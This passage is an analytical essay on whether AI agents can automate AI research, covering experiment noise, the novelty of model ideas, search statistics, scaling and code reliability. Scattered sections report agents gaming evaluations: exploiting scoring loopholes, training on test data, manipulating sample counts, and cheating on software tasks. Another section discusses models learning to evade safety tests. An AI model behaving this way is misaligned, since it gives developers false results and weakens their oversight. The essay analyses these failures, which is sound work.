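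A proof checker returns the same result every time and usually needs very little compute, so an agent can try a thousand proofs and keep the one that works. Training experiments are slower and noisier. Suppose again that scores vary by about one point between runs, and that a new method adds half a point. To detect that gain at two standard errors, a researcher needs about 32 runs of the new method and 32 of the old. If each run takes 40 GPU-hours, the comparison uses 2,560 of the 3,000 GPU-hours that Epoch provided, so the agent can test roughly one idea this carefully.

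A failed training run is also harder to interpret than a failed proof. A proof checker identifies the line where the argument breaks down, but a disappointing run may mean that the idea is bad, the code has a bug, or the learning rate is wrong for a good method. An agent that abandons ideas too soon will lose original ones in particular, because familiar methods come with settings that are known to work.

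If feedback is the main difference, agents should do better on machine-learning problems where experiments are quick and the target is easy to measure. There is some evidence that they do. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents look for training methods that reduce problems such as deception and flattery in a language model. Each trial took about 30 minutes on one GPU and was scored on public benchmarks. Across ten such problems, the agents' best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. The agents' methods also worked on a held-out benchmark and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Starting the agents from the researchers' ideas did not improve their results, which is some evidence against the view that models need people to supply original ideas.

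Anthropic reports an even larger difference on the problem of getting a weak model to supervise a stronger one. Two researchers spent about a week on it and closed 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the performance of the strong model trained on correct answers. A group of agents closed 97% in 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of compute. But the agents' result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models, and people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric. An agent with a fast, precise score can invent a method that scores very well but serves the intended purpose less well.

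### What happens to model-written ideas

Reviewers who only read a proposal can't easily judge whether the idea is good. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, recruited 43 researchers to carry out research ideas about language models. They randomly assigned 19 of them an idea from a human expert and 24 an idea from a system using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without telling them the source. The researchers could adjust experimental details but not the core method. They spent an average of 103 hours each and wrote a short paper, and 58 expert reviewers scored the finished projects blind. Other reviewers had already scored the same ideas as proposals, on the same scale of one to ten.

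| | Human ideas, proposal | Human ideas, finished project | AI ideas, proposal | AI ideas, finished project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

The AI ideas scored higher than the human ideas on every measure when judged as proposals, but lower on all of them once the projects were finished. When each idea's review scores are averaged, the final differences are not statistically significant, but the AI ideas' larger drops are significant on all four measures. Even on novelty, the AI ideas lost about a point. The study used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, so it is weak evidence about what current models can invent. It is better evidence that how novel a proposal seems is a poor guide to its value.

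Very few of the ideas that agents keep after testing them are new. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) examined how 252 solutions to AI research tasks worked, taking the best of three for each pairing of model and task. Most combined established techniques. Only three (1.2%) counted as novel after a manual review, and these reframed a particular task instead of introducing a new technical component. Sixteen (6.3%) exploited loopholes in the evaluation, so an agent that departed from standard techniques was more likely to have found a way around the test than a better method.

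*Can LLM Agents Discover?* (Bhushan, Zhang and Wang, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of novelty on ten machine-learning competition tasks. A solution can differ from the agent's own earlier attempts or from everything in a collection of human solutions. The agents found unfamiliar solutions but could not turn that novelty into better performance. This fits the earlier results. Models can produce unusual ideas, but they are weak at judging which ones are worth pursuing and at making them work.

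One remedy is to run the experiments and show the model the results. *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (Si, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that turns a model's ideas into code, runs the code on GPUs and returns the scores. The model wrote 50 or 80 ideas in each round. After the first round, some had to combine the strengths of earlier successes, while the rest had to be completely different from previous ideas. The share of combinations grew over ten rounds.

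The post-training task was to improve GRPO for a small mathematics model. The search raised accuracy from 48.0% to 69.4%, compared with 68.8% for the best student in a Stanford graduate class with the same assignment. The winning solution removed two standard parts of GRPO and carefully tuned the rest. In the pretraining task, the search cut the time needed to train a small language model to a target loss from 35.9 minutes to 19.7 minutes. Its best recipe combined several changes to the network with tuning and an average of saved checkpoints. The best human time was 2.1 minutes, set in a long public contest in which people built on one another's records.

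These gains all came from combinations. The feedback clearly helped, since the search did much better than asking the model for the same number of ideas and keeping the best. But only Claude Opus 4.5 kept finding better solutions as the search went on, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 levelled off after a few rounds.

Si and colleagues then used the experimental scores to train a 30-billion-parameter model to produce better ideas. The average idea improved but the best one did not, because the model converged on a few simple changes that were easy to implement. Rewarding ideas that work favours safe ideas over ambitious ones, since an ambitious idea often fails the first time and gets no reward. A research loop depends much more on the occasional excellent idea than on a good average, so this kind of training could make a model look like a better researcher while narrowing what it can discover.

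Agents have more trouble when the question has no score attached. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), agents worked for six days on the central questions of two unpublished papers, and the papers' authors graded the results. One task was to find a way to control a chatbot's personality precisely, and the other was to design a fault detector for a type of neural network. According to Huxiu's *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026), a reprint of a report from *Nature*, the system used Claude Opus 4.8 and had $3,000 of computing credits for each paper. It ran hundreds of experiments and produced some minor findings, but the authors gave it two out of six on one task and one out of six on the other. It settled on its hypotheses too early and did not go back when the methods failed. A second model in a different scaffold failed in the same way.

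Two papers are a small sample, and Opus 4.8 was no longer the strongest model by then. In the contest described in *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming*, it could not improve on the best known way to train an image classifier, while Fable 5 could. *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (2026) reports more encouraging results on questions without a fixed score. Its agents worked without internet access or human help on problems such as how one language model can pass a behavioural trait to another through apparently unrelated data. Some of their findings were new or coincided with work other researchers were doing at the same time.

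### What scale and private records would change

These studies used very little compute by the standards of an AI company. A developer with 100,000 GPUs can use 3,000 GPU-hours in under two minutes. It could repeat each comparison until the noise no longer mattered, and keep testing a promising idea after a few bad runs. Repeating the runs would also have made it pointless for the agents in InnovationEval to fish for lucky results, because new runs would have exposed them.

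More attempts also help with rare ideas. If one attempt in a thousand leads to something as good as SDPO, 3,000 independent attempts have a 95% chance of producing at least one. But attempts by copies of the same model are not independent, because the copies have the same training and tend to make the same first guesses, so the real chance could be much lower. A developer can vary the prompts, models and starting points, but the search by Si and colleagues levelled off early, which suggests that telling a model to think of something completely different has a limited effect.

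Private research records would mainly help a model combine existing methods. They contain unpublished methods it could use and failed runs, from which it could learn what not to repeat and how large a gain must be to stand out from noise. They could also record the settings that made a difficult method work, which might have kept Fable 5.1 from giving up on SDPO. But Fable 5 had the whole SDPO paper and still fell short, so information alone is not enough. Since the records describe what the company's staff thought worth trying, they are a poor source of ideas that nobody there has considered.

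A company that generates thousands of proposals also has to choose which ones to test, and would probably want a model to do this. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) cites evidence that model-written reviews overemphasize technical validity and focus less on novelty than expert reviews do. A model reviewer might well reject the most original proposals before anyone had tested them.

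## Finding improvements by trying many and testing them

A company that can afford to test a proposal doesn't need anyone's opinion of it. Testing many proposals is also the usual answer to the objection that improvements to language models are too hard to find.

Improvements get rarer as more people look for them. The nanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed loss in the least time on eight GPUs. Training took 45 minutes in early 2024 and about 3 minutes by January 2025. The record then stayed near 3 minutes until July, by which time the code already contained a long list of optimisations. Over the next three months the record fell to 2 minutes 20 seconds, according to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*. People were still finding improvements in code that seemed to have none left, though the list of records doesn't show how many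 failed attempts preceded each one.

### How many attempts it takes

If every attempt succeeds with the same probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the probability of at least one success in *k* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of producing an improvement, as Helm-Burger guesses, 1,000 attempts have a 63% chance of producing at least one, and 3,000 have a 95% chance, as in the earlier SDPO example. As a rule of thumb, a 95% chance takes about 3/*p* attempts. If the formula holds, the search can still find improvements that are ten times rarer, but it needs ten times as many attempts.

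The weak point, again, is the assumption that attempts are independent. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a useful idea is within the model's reach and a 50% chance that it is not. If it is within reach, each attempt has a 0.2% chance of finding it. The average success rate per attempt is still 0.1%, but 1,000 attempts now have only a 43% chance of success, 3,000 have just under 50%, and no number of attempts can raise the chance above 50%. After the first few thousand failures, the developer should conclude that the idea is probably out of reach and change the search.

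Yang reports that an automated search over training methods can cover more configurations than researchers could explore by hand. However, a large search can still return to the same few ideas, and several runs that find the same idea have made only one discovery. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* reports that in the image-classifier contest mentioned earlier, four of Claude Fable 5's five runs used some form of progressive resizing, which means training on small versions of the images first, because they take less computing, and on larger ones later. The idea was good, and none of the public entries had used it, although it was standard in similar contests on another set of images.

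Switching to a different model produces fewer new ideas than one might hope. In Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* (2026), 18 AI models worked on the same optimisation problem, and almost all found the same winning ideas.

### Building on earlier successes

The simplest search takes many samples from the same starting point and keeps the best. Evolutionary search uses the successful candidates as starting points for the next round. The difference is large when a good result needs several changes at once.

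Suppose a result needs three changes, and each attempt has a 1% chance of finding any given one. The chance of finding all three in a single attempt is one in a million. A search that keeps each change it finds while looking for the others needs only about 200 attempts on average.

Trying many changes and keeping those that test better works only if each change helps by itself, and helps enough for the test to detect it. If two changes hurt performance separately but improve it together, a search that accepts only improvements will reject both. For this reason, evolutionary systems often keep an archive of varied candidates, including some that are not the current best. *The State of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a practitioner's survey, describes one such system, the Darwin Gödel Machine, which rewrites its own scaffold and went from 20% to 50% on a programming benchmark. In Prime Intellect's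 contest, when single changes stopped helping, Fable 5 began to test pairs of changes that were worse individually but better in combination.

Building on earlier results takes longer, because each round has to wait for the one before. It also makes mistakes more harmful, because if a useless change passes the test, every later candidate inherits it.

### Why most apparent improvements are false

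The commenters on *Will GPT-5 be able to self-improve?* were right to worry about false positives, at least if the developer relies on a single test. Suppose a developer runs a million candidates through three tests in sequence, and 1,000 of the candidates are real improvements while the rest are duds. Each test passes 80% of the real improvements that reach it. The first test is quick and crude, and also passes 5% of the duds. The second and third are more careful, and each passes 1% of the duds that reach it.

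| | Real improvements | Duds | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before testing | 1,000 | 999,000 | 0.1% |
| After the first test | 800 | 49,950 | 1.6% |
| After the second test | 640 | 500 | 56% |
| After the third test | 512 | 5 | 99% |

A developer who stopped after the first test would adopt about 62 duds for every real improvement. Two more tests nearly eliminate the duds. Each test multiplies the odds that a surviving candidate is real by the pass rate for real improvements divided by the pass rate for duds. That ratio is 16 for the first test (80% divided by 5%) and 80 for each of the others, so the odds rise from 1 to 999 before testing to about 100 to 1 after all three tests.

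The tests also reject nearly half of the real improvements, since only 51% pass all three. This loss hardly matters with a million candidates, but it does in a smaller search. A 95% chance of finding and keeping at least one real improvement takes about 5,850 attempts, compared with 3,000 if the tests rejected none of them.

All of this assumes that the tests' errors are independent, and often they aren't. Removing momentum from Defazio's method, for example, did harm only at large batch sizes. Suppose one dud in a thousand has a flaw that none of the three tests can detect. These 999 duds pass every time and outnumber the 512 real improvements, so the share of survivors that are real falls from 99% to 34%.

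A fourth test of the same kind would remove another fifth of the real improvements and none of the hidden duds, so the share of real improvements among the remaining changes would fall to 29%. The developer would do better with a test that differs from the others in some important way, such as batch size, training length or the data used for scoring.

### What staged testing costs

The number of training runs a test needs depends on how large an effect it has to detect. For a test to pass 80% of real improvements and only 5% of changes that don't help, the typical gain must be about 2.5 times the random error in the comparison. To pass only 1% of the changes that don't help, it must be about 3.2 times the error. Averaging over more runs reduces the error only in proportion to the square root of the number of runs, so detecting a gain half as large takes four times as many. This is why so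 much of Helm-Burger's case rests on strong improvements, which would be obvious in tiny models.

Larger models take much more compute to test. OpenRSI, a project that builds benchmarks for AI research agents, has published a sample task in which an agent improves an optimiser on six models of increasing size. The smallest has 550 million parameters and uses 17.6 GPU-hours. The largest has 2.5 billion parameters and uses 2,932 GPU-hours. That is 167 times as many GPU-hours for less than five times the parameters, partly because the largest model trains on more text.

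Suppose the developer in the example above runs its first test on the smallest of these models, its second on a model with 1.4 billion parameters that takes 302.5 GPU-hours, and its third on the largest. With one run per candidate at each stage, the tests take about 36 million GPU-hours in total. A developer with 100,000 GPUs would need 15 days, compared with more than three years if it tested all million candidates on the largest model.

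At an assumed price of $2 per GPU-hour, the staged version costs about $73 million, well above Helm-Burger's "millions of dollars". Nearly half of that pays for the first test. Using a smaller model for that test, so that each run takes a tenth of a GPU-hour, would cut the total to about 19 million GPU-hours. But smaller models are less reliable guides to large ones, and even the largest model here is tiny compared with the ones AI companies sell.

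### Why the best score is too high

A search also overstates the gains it finds, much as the reruns in InnovationEval did, because the top candidate's score usually reflects luck as well as quality.

Suppose the true effects of 1,000 changes vary around zero with a standard deviation of half a point, and the noise in a single run has a standard deviation of one point. The best score will be about 3.6 points above the starting point. Only a fifth of the variance in scores comes from real differences, so the winner's true gain will be about 0.7 points on average. If the developer runs each candidate four times and averages the results, the best score falls to about 2.3 points above the starting point, but the winner's true gain rises to about 1.1 points.

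The simplest remedy is to rerun the winner with new random seeds, the numbers that determine a run's random choices, such as the order of the data. These new runs weren't used to pick the winner, so their average is a fair estimate of its performance. But new seeds don't help if the developer uses the same validation text every time. After hundreds of experiments, the search may have found changes that happen to suit that text, and only fresh text would expose them.

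Karpathy's autoresearch experiment, described earlier, is a small example of such a search. The agent edited a training script, trained a tiny model for five minutes, and kept the edit if the loss on the validation text improved. It kept 20 of 700 edits, but that is not by itself evidence that it found real improvements. If 3% of useless edits pass the test by luck, 700 useless edits would produce about 21 apparent improvements.

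The better evidence is that the edits, as a group, still helped on a model twice as deep. According to adlrocha's *Auto-research*, the time needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 language model, fell from 2.02 to 1.80 hours. The average gain of about 0.6% per edit is hard to confirm one edit at a time, so a few of the 20 may well not have helped. Some gains from one session did not appear in the next, and Karpathy himself called them "fragile". adlrocha also raises the worry about scoring hundreds of experiments on the same data.

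### The training-speed task

A search for improvements is much more reliable when each candidate can be scored precisely. For example, Anthropic gives each new model a program that trains a small language model and asks it to make the program run as fast as possible while still passing correctness checks. Timing a program is quick, and the gains on this task are usually far larger than the noise in the timings.

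In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the program about 3 times faster on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. Anthropic reports that a skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. The company warns that the speed-up depends heavily on how inefficient the original program is, and cautions against reading it as a speed-up of real training. The comparison between models is more informative, because they all start from the same code.

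Even this test was flawed, because running time depends on the computer's processor and Anthropic had not fixed which type each attempt would use. In a system card (a report that accompanies a new model) for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic published a repeat of the test from June 2026 with the same processor configuration throughout and about 30 attempts per model.

| Model | Speed-up as first published | Speed-up in the repeat |
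|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 2.99× | 3.95× |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 16.53× | 16.45× |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 34.77× | 50.67× |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 42.42× | 60.81× |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | none | 32.64× |
| Claude Mythos 5 | none | 69.61× |

The system card gives the published figure for Mythos Preview as 42.42, whereas Anthropic's essay gives 52. The improvement over the year was rapid by either figure. But some scores changed by more than 40% between the two versions of the test, while Mythos 5 beat Mythos Preview by only 14% in the repeat. If a company had used the original test to choose between two similar models, its choice could have depended on the processors used.

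Opus 4.8 did worse than its predecessor because it usually judged its result good enough after one round of follow-up optimisation and stopped. Its best attempts were nearly as good as its predecessor's best. A developer could fix much of this by having the scaffold prompt the model to continue.

The task is weaker evidence about improvements that are hard to detect. An agent can time a faster program in moments, but it may need dozens of runs to confirm that a training method is slightly better. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) omits the whole group of automated research tests that included this task, because recent models had exceeded the highest human baselines on many of them.

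### The optimiser contest

Prime Intellect's contest is closer to real training research because its score is noisy. It used a version of the nanoGPT speedrun in which entrants change only the optimiser and related settings. The score is the number of training steps a 124-million-parameter model needs to reach a loss of 3.28, and fewer is better. The company made 153 attempts with 18 models. Each attempt had eight GPUs and no internet access, and the longest lasted almost nine days.

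The agents started from a method that needed 3,290 steps, and the best human entry needed 2,600. Fable 5 got down to 2,726, which closed 82% of the gap. Claude Opus 5 came next with 54%, and GPT-5.5 closed 8%.

The 82% figure needs some qualification. The contest's organisers had not yet accepted the claimed human record. Prime Intellect also made at least three attempts with most models and continued only the most promising one after about a day, so the published results are the best of several. Fable 5's attempt lasted 8.7 days and Opus 5's lasted 2.9. After 24 hours, Fable 5 led by 35 steps, less than the typical 54-step difference between two attempts by the same model. None of the agents produced a fundamentally new method. Their successful changes all resembled published ones, which the models may have seen in training.

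To claim a record, an agent had to run its method on eight fixed seeds and get an average loss below 3.27859, rather than just below 3.28. The margin is meant to exclude lucky results. A method whose true loss is exactly 3.28 would pass about once in a thousand tries, but an agent that submitted 100 different methods of this quality would have about a 10% chance of getting at least one through.

Prime Intellect's instructions included an estimate of the noise that was slightly too high, and in 62 of about 100 attempts the agent measured the noise itself. These attempts were concentrated among the best results. In 42 of the 62, the agent also found that two runs with the same seed give slightly different losses, because GPU calculations are not perfectly repeatable. This variation is much smaller than the variation between seeds, so an agent can compare two methods on the same seed, and most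 of the random variation affects both equally and cancels out. If this cuts the noise to a third, the comparison needs only a ninth as many runs.

Weaker agents lost many real improvements because they rejected whole families of ideas after a single seed, or treated a crash in their own code as proof that an idea was bad. Grok 4.5 twice rejected a useful change because of its own bugs. In the earlier calculation, each test passed 80% of real improvements, and 512 out of 1,000 survived. If each test passed 30%, 27 would survive. Good experimental practice can therefore matter as much as the number of ideas.

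The stronger agents also revisited earlier decisions. Opus 5 set a record by retuning a setting because the rest of the method had changed. Kimi K3 removed two components that had helped it set an earlier record, after a later change made them useless.

Agents in an earlier experiment kept adding components to their methods and rarely tried removing any. In Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), two agents using GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 carried out about 10,000 training runs over two weeks, using 14,000 GPU-hours. They reduced the number of steps to 2,930, compared with a human baseline of 2,990. When Prime Intellect had one agent prune its best method, the record improved by about 20 steps, because some of the components had been making the method worse.

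These agents depended on reading other people's entries. One of the most useful ideas came from a public proposal that Claude found only after a restart. When the rules required every idea to be new, neither agent could improve on the baseline. People also intervened about 100 times, mostly to check on progress, but also to restart agents or stop them from breaking the rules.

Prime Intellect cites a similar test by the company Intology in which agents recovered much less, under 10% of five months of human progress. These percentages depend heavily on the starting point, the time allowed and the rules, so the 82% applies to one contest, not to AI research in general. It is clearer that agents have improved. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (Zhao et al., 2025) found that agents struggled to reproduce known speedrun improvements even with detailed hints.

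### From small models to large ones

Even a real improvement in a small model may not help a large one. Prime Intellect says it has no strong conviction that methods from its contest would scale or that anyone would use them in real training.

A gain can shrink so gradually that early tests look encouraging. Suppose the part of the loss that training can still remove is proportional to *C*⁻⁰·⁰⁵⁰, where *C* is the training compute relative to the first test. With a proposed change, it is proportional to 0.98 × *C*⁻⁰·⁰⁴⁸. The change makes this part of the loss 2% lower at the first test but makes additional compute slightly less useful.

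| Training compute | Effect of the change on the loss |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0% lower |
| 10 | 1.5% lower |
| 100 | 1.1% lower |
| 1,000 | 0.6% lower |
| 10,000 | 0.2% lower |
| 100,000 | 0.3% higher |

A developer who followed Helm-Burger's plan of testing at one size after another would see this change help at five sizes in a row before it did harm. The advantage shrinks by about half a percentage point each time, but the developer could see this warning sign only if the noise were well below half a point.

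A small first test can also reject a change that slightly harms a small model but would greatly improve a large one, and nobody then learns that it would have helped. The Transformer's advantage over earlier designs grew with scale, so the wrongly rejected changes may include some of the most valuable ones. A developer can reduce the problem by testing at several small sizes and promoting changes whose results improve with size, even if they start out behind, but the first stage then takes more compute.

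Some small-scale discoveries carry over to larger models. Muon, an optimiser that evens out each update so that a few directions don't dominate it, became prominent through the nanoGPT speedrun. Developers later used it in much larger models such as GLM-4.5 and Kimi K2 (METR, 2026). People developed Muon, so it is evidence that small contests can produce methods that scale, but weaker evidence that agents will find them. By April 2026, AI agents had set four of the recent speedrun records. Autoresearch's gains held on a model twice as deep, but commercial models are far larger still. The method that Anthropic's agents found for supervising a stronger model did not transfer cleanly to production scale.

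### When a candidate can game the score

Noise affects the scores of good and bad candidates alike, but a fault in the scoring program raises the scores of only the candidates that exploit it. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks, it detected cheating more often than with any other public model it had evaluated on the same scaffold.

A larger search is more likely to find candidates that exploit faults in the scoring program. Suppose one candidate in 10,000 exploits such a fault and appears to improve more than any candidate that doesn't. A million candidates would include about 100 of these, and they would rank above all the others. Repeating the test doesn't remove them if each repetition has the same fault.

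*The State of Recursive Self-Improvement* reports that in PostTrainBench, a benchmark in which agents post-train a language model, some agents trained on the test data and others submitted a model that somebody else had already tuned. The survey mainly recommends keeping the scoring program where the search can't alter it. This prevents tampering, but if the score is a poor measure of what the developer wants, a candidate can still follow every rule and score well for the wrong reason.

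Strict rules can prevent cheating in a simple setting. In Prime Intellect's earlier runs, some agents had manipulated the number of samples to pass the statistical test. For the 18-model contest, the company fixed the seeds and the verification program, and had a separate language model audit every attempt once an hour. After hundreds of reports with no cheating, it stopped the hourly audits. But the contest's measure, the number of steps needed to reach a given loss, is unusually simple.

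Developers also select for safety, which is much harder to measure. Suppose a company has 1,000 candidate models. Of these, 800 misbehave in ways its tests detect, 150 behave well, and 50 misbehave only where the tests won't detect it. The company rejects every model that fails, which removes most of the bad ones. But a quarter of the 200 that remain misbehave undetected, compared with one in twenty before the selection, so a clean result is less reassuring than it looks.

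METR has a similar worry about future models. It found GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehaviour fairly overt, and took this as a sign that OpenAI would also notice more serious misbehaviour. METR says it could become more concerned if later models show far fewer faults, because they may have learned to evade detection. It approves of OpenAI's decision not to train against the model's written reasoning, since such training would push the model to hide its intentions.

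A company can partly protect itself by keeping a few safety tests out of the loop and using them only to measure the final model. But if that model fails and the company adjusts its training until a later model passes, those tests have become part of the selection too, and the company needs new ones.

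## Whether unreliable code stops the loop

Every search described so far relies on code that does what the agent intended. A research project needs a lot of code, because the agent has to prepare data, edit the training program, launch runs, compute scores and build on the results. If each step is right 99% of the time and a single mistake spoils the outcome, a 100-step project has a 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, chance of success. At 95% per step, the chance is about 0.6%.

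The argument is strong because it applies even if the model is a good programmer. A chain of 1,000 steps needs 99.99% reliability per step to succeed nine times in ten. A research loop could be much longer, since each new model depends on code that earlier models wrote.

### What tests and retries change

This calculation assumes that nobody notices a mistake along the way, but programmers test their work as they go. Suppose again that an agent gets 1% of steps wrong, but now tests catch nine in ten of these errors and never reject correct work, and the agent redoes any step that fails. Each attempt has a 0.9% chance of producing an error that the tests catch and a 0.1% chance of producing one that they miss, so about 0.1% of the steps the agent accepts are wrong. Its chance of getting through 100 steps without an error rises from 37% to 90%, with about one extra attempt in total.

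More generally, if a step goes wrong with probability *e* and tests catch a share *c* of the errors, the share of accepted steps that are wrong is

*e*(1 − *c*) / (1 − *ec*)

| Reliability per step | Success over 100 steps, no tests | Success when tests catch nine errors in ten | Extra attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.003% | 33% | 10 |
| 95% | 0.6% | 59% | 5 |
| 99% | 37% | 90% | 1 |
| 99.9% | 90% | 99% | 0.1 |

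Tests of this quality help about as much as a model that makes a tenth as many errors. Their timing also matters. If the agent tests only the finished chain and starts over whenever the tests find a fault, it needs 233 steps on average and succeeds 85% of the time.

A retry helps only if the agent might do better the second time. A model that misunderstands a software library may repeat the same mistake indefinitely. But repeated failure is easy to notice, and the scaffold can then call a different model or a person.

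Errors that the tests miss are a bigger problem. They account for all of the remaining 10% risk in the example, and no number of retries will reduce it. The developer would need a different kind of test.

### Errors that raise no alarm

Some errors are obvious because a program crashes or a test fails. Anthropic describes a case in which a routine upgrade began to crash tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the computing cluster and little else. Claude tried one setting at a time until it found an obscure debugging flag that triggered the crash, then reproduced the fault and confirmed a fix. The work took about two hours and would normally have taken two to three days. The problem was hard, but Claude could check each attempt reliably because a job either crashed or didn't.

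Many mistakes in machine learning give no such signal. A training program with a bug usually still trains a model, and the model usually gets a believable score.

For example, a bug in the loss calculation can make a model appear to improve when it hasn't. Training programs process texts in batches and pad the shorter texts with filler tokens to make them all the same length. The loss should ignore the filler, which is trivial to predict. Suppose a model's loss on real text is 3.00, but a bug also counts the filler, at a loss of about zero. If 10% of the tokens are filler, the program reports a loss of 2.70. An agent then tries a new way of grouping the texts, which happens to raise the share of filler to 12%, and the reported loss falls to 2.64. This looks like an improvement of about 2%, but the model is no better. Repeating the comparison with new random seeds would give the same false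 result.

Leaked test data has a similar effect. Suppose a model can solve 60% of the problems in a test, but 5% of the problems are in its training data and it gets all of those right. Its score rises to 62%, which is a plausible gain from a new data recipe.

Silent errors matter more to a research loop than crashes do. Suppose an agent runs 1,000 experiments. 200 crash, 10 others have a silent bug that inflates the score, and another 5 contain a real improvement. Rerunning the crashed experiments adds at most 20% to the computing bill, if every rerun works. But 10 of the 15 apparent improvements are false, and later agents will build on them. A silent bug can also lower the score of a good idea, and nobody is likely to investigate a disappointing result that looks normal.

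### What went wrong with SWE-bench

Silent errors can survive a lot of expert checking. SWE-bench Verified, for a time the standard test of AI programming, consists of 500 real problems from open-source Python projects. The model gets a bug report and the code from before the fix, and must write a change that passes tests it can't see. Three software engineers independently reviewed each problem before OpenAI released the set in 2024.

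OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, for two reasons explained in its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). The first was that many tests rejected correct solutions. The company audited 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Some tests required a specific function name that the bug report never mentioned, and others checked for features outside the task. The flawed problems make up about 16% of the benchmark, so a model with no inside knowledge could hardly have scored above 84%.

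The second reason was that every leading model OpenAI examined could reproduce from memory the original fix, or exact details of the problem statement, for at least some tasks. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the hidden tests required a parameter that the task description did not ask for, and the model recalled in its written reasoning roughly which version of the software had introduced it.

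One fault lowered scores and the other raised them, so the totals never looked absurd. The best score rose from 74.9% to 80.9% over six months, which could easily have been mistaken for slow, steady progress.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and later withdrew that advice too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken. The best models passed 80.3% of the public tasks, so if the estimate is right, the broken tasks they passed make up at least a tenth of the total.

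Some of the broken tasks had tests that checked too little, so incomplete fixes could pass. Experienced engineers judged this to be the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks. AI agents and a researcher, who made the final judgment, put the figure at only 4.1%. If the engineers were right, the agents' review missed more than half of these cases.

People wrote the code and tests in these benchmarks, and AI research has always had to cope with mistakes like these. Silent errors would stop an automated loop only if models made far more of them than people do, or wrote code faster than it could be checked.

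### Claude's code at Anthropic

Before February 2025, Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of the code Anthropic merged into its shared codebase. By May 2026, it wrote more than 80%. It wrote over 90% of contributions in September, according to 金融界's *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026), a Chinese report on the company's amended securities filing.

The increase from 80% to 90% may partly reflect a difference in what Anthropic counted. The May figure covers lines merged into production. By then, Anthropic's leaders were already estimating 90% or more when they included scripts and experimental code.

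Neither figure measures reliability directly. Engineers would presumably not keep merging code that kept failing, so the high share is some evidence that Claude's code usually works. But according to the same filing, each engineer's daily code output in the third quarter was over 45 times the 2024 average. If bugs per line had stayed constant, each engineer would now be responsible for over 45 times as many bugs.

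Anthropic's success rates are more informative. On the most open-ended tasks, where the engineer has no clear specification and doesn't know what the answer will look like, Claude succeeded in 76% of sessions in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. Staff also corrected Claude or took over from it less and less often during the previous year. At a 76% success rate, Claude would complete four such tasks in a row only a third of the time, so a long project would still need checks between tasks.

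A Claude model judged these sessions, counting one as a success if the agent clearly did what the user wanted without needing correction. This standard works well for errors that an engineer notices and complains about, but if an experiment had a mistake in its loss and the engineer accepted the result, the judge could easily have counted the session as a success. The judge may also share some of the agent's blind spots, as Zenil's comparison of model families suggests.

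Code also has to be clear enough for others to build on, because later agents in the loop modify the work of earlier ones. Anthropic's staff don't fully agree on how well Claude does this, but many think its code was worse than human code in late 2025 and about as good by mid-2026. The company expected it to be better than human code within a year. Anthropic sells the model, though its staff also work with the code every day.

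Anthropic now has an automated Claude reviewer read every proposed code change before it can be merged. Anthropic checked past incidents on claude.ai, its chatbot website, and found that this reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs that caused them. These bugs were hard to catch, since all of them had passed the checks in use at the time. In the earlier example, a reviewer that caught a third of the errors missed by tests would raise the chance of completing 100 steps correctly from 90% to about 93%.

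The finding is limited as evidence about a research loop. Anthropic presents the bugs as its own engineers' mistakes, and Claude may be worse at spotting the kinds of mistakes it makes itself. The analysis also covers only bugs that eventually caused an incident, and a research bug such as a leaked test set may never cause one.

### Tests designed outside the company

FrontierCode 2.0, a benchmark from the coding company Cognition, measures whether a project's maintainers would accept a model's change. More than 20 open-source developers wrote tasks based on projects they maintain, and spent over 40 hours on each task. They also wrote the grading criteria, some of which are blocking. A change that fails any blocking criterion scores zero. Otherwise, its score is a weighted total of all the criteria.

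Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1%, ahead of GPT-6 Astra at 42.8% and Gemini 4 Carbon at 41.1%. The share of Fable's changes that meet every blocking criterion must be at least 49.1% and is probably higher, because a change that meets them all can still lose points on other criteria. The score therefore does not mean that maintainers would merge 49.1% of its changes.

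The benchmark is useful here because many of its criteria concern silent errors. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) calls one group of these criteria "thoroughness". For example, a bug report may describe a fault in one part of a program when a similar part nearby has the same fault. An agent that repairs only the reported fault does what the report literally asked but leaves the program broken.

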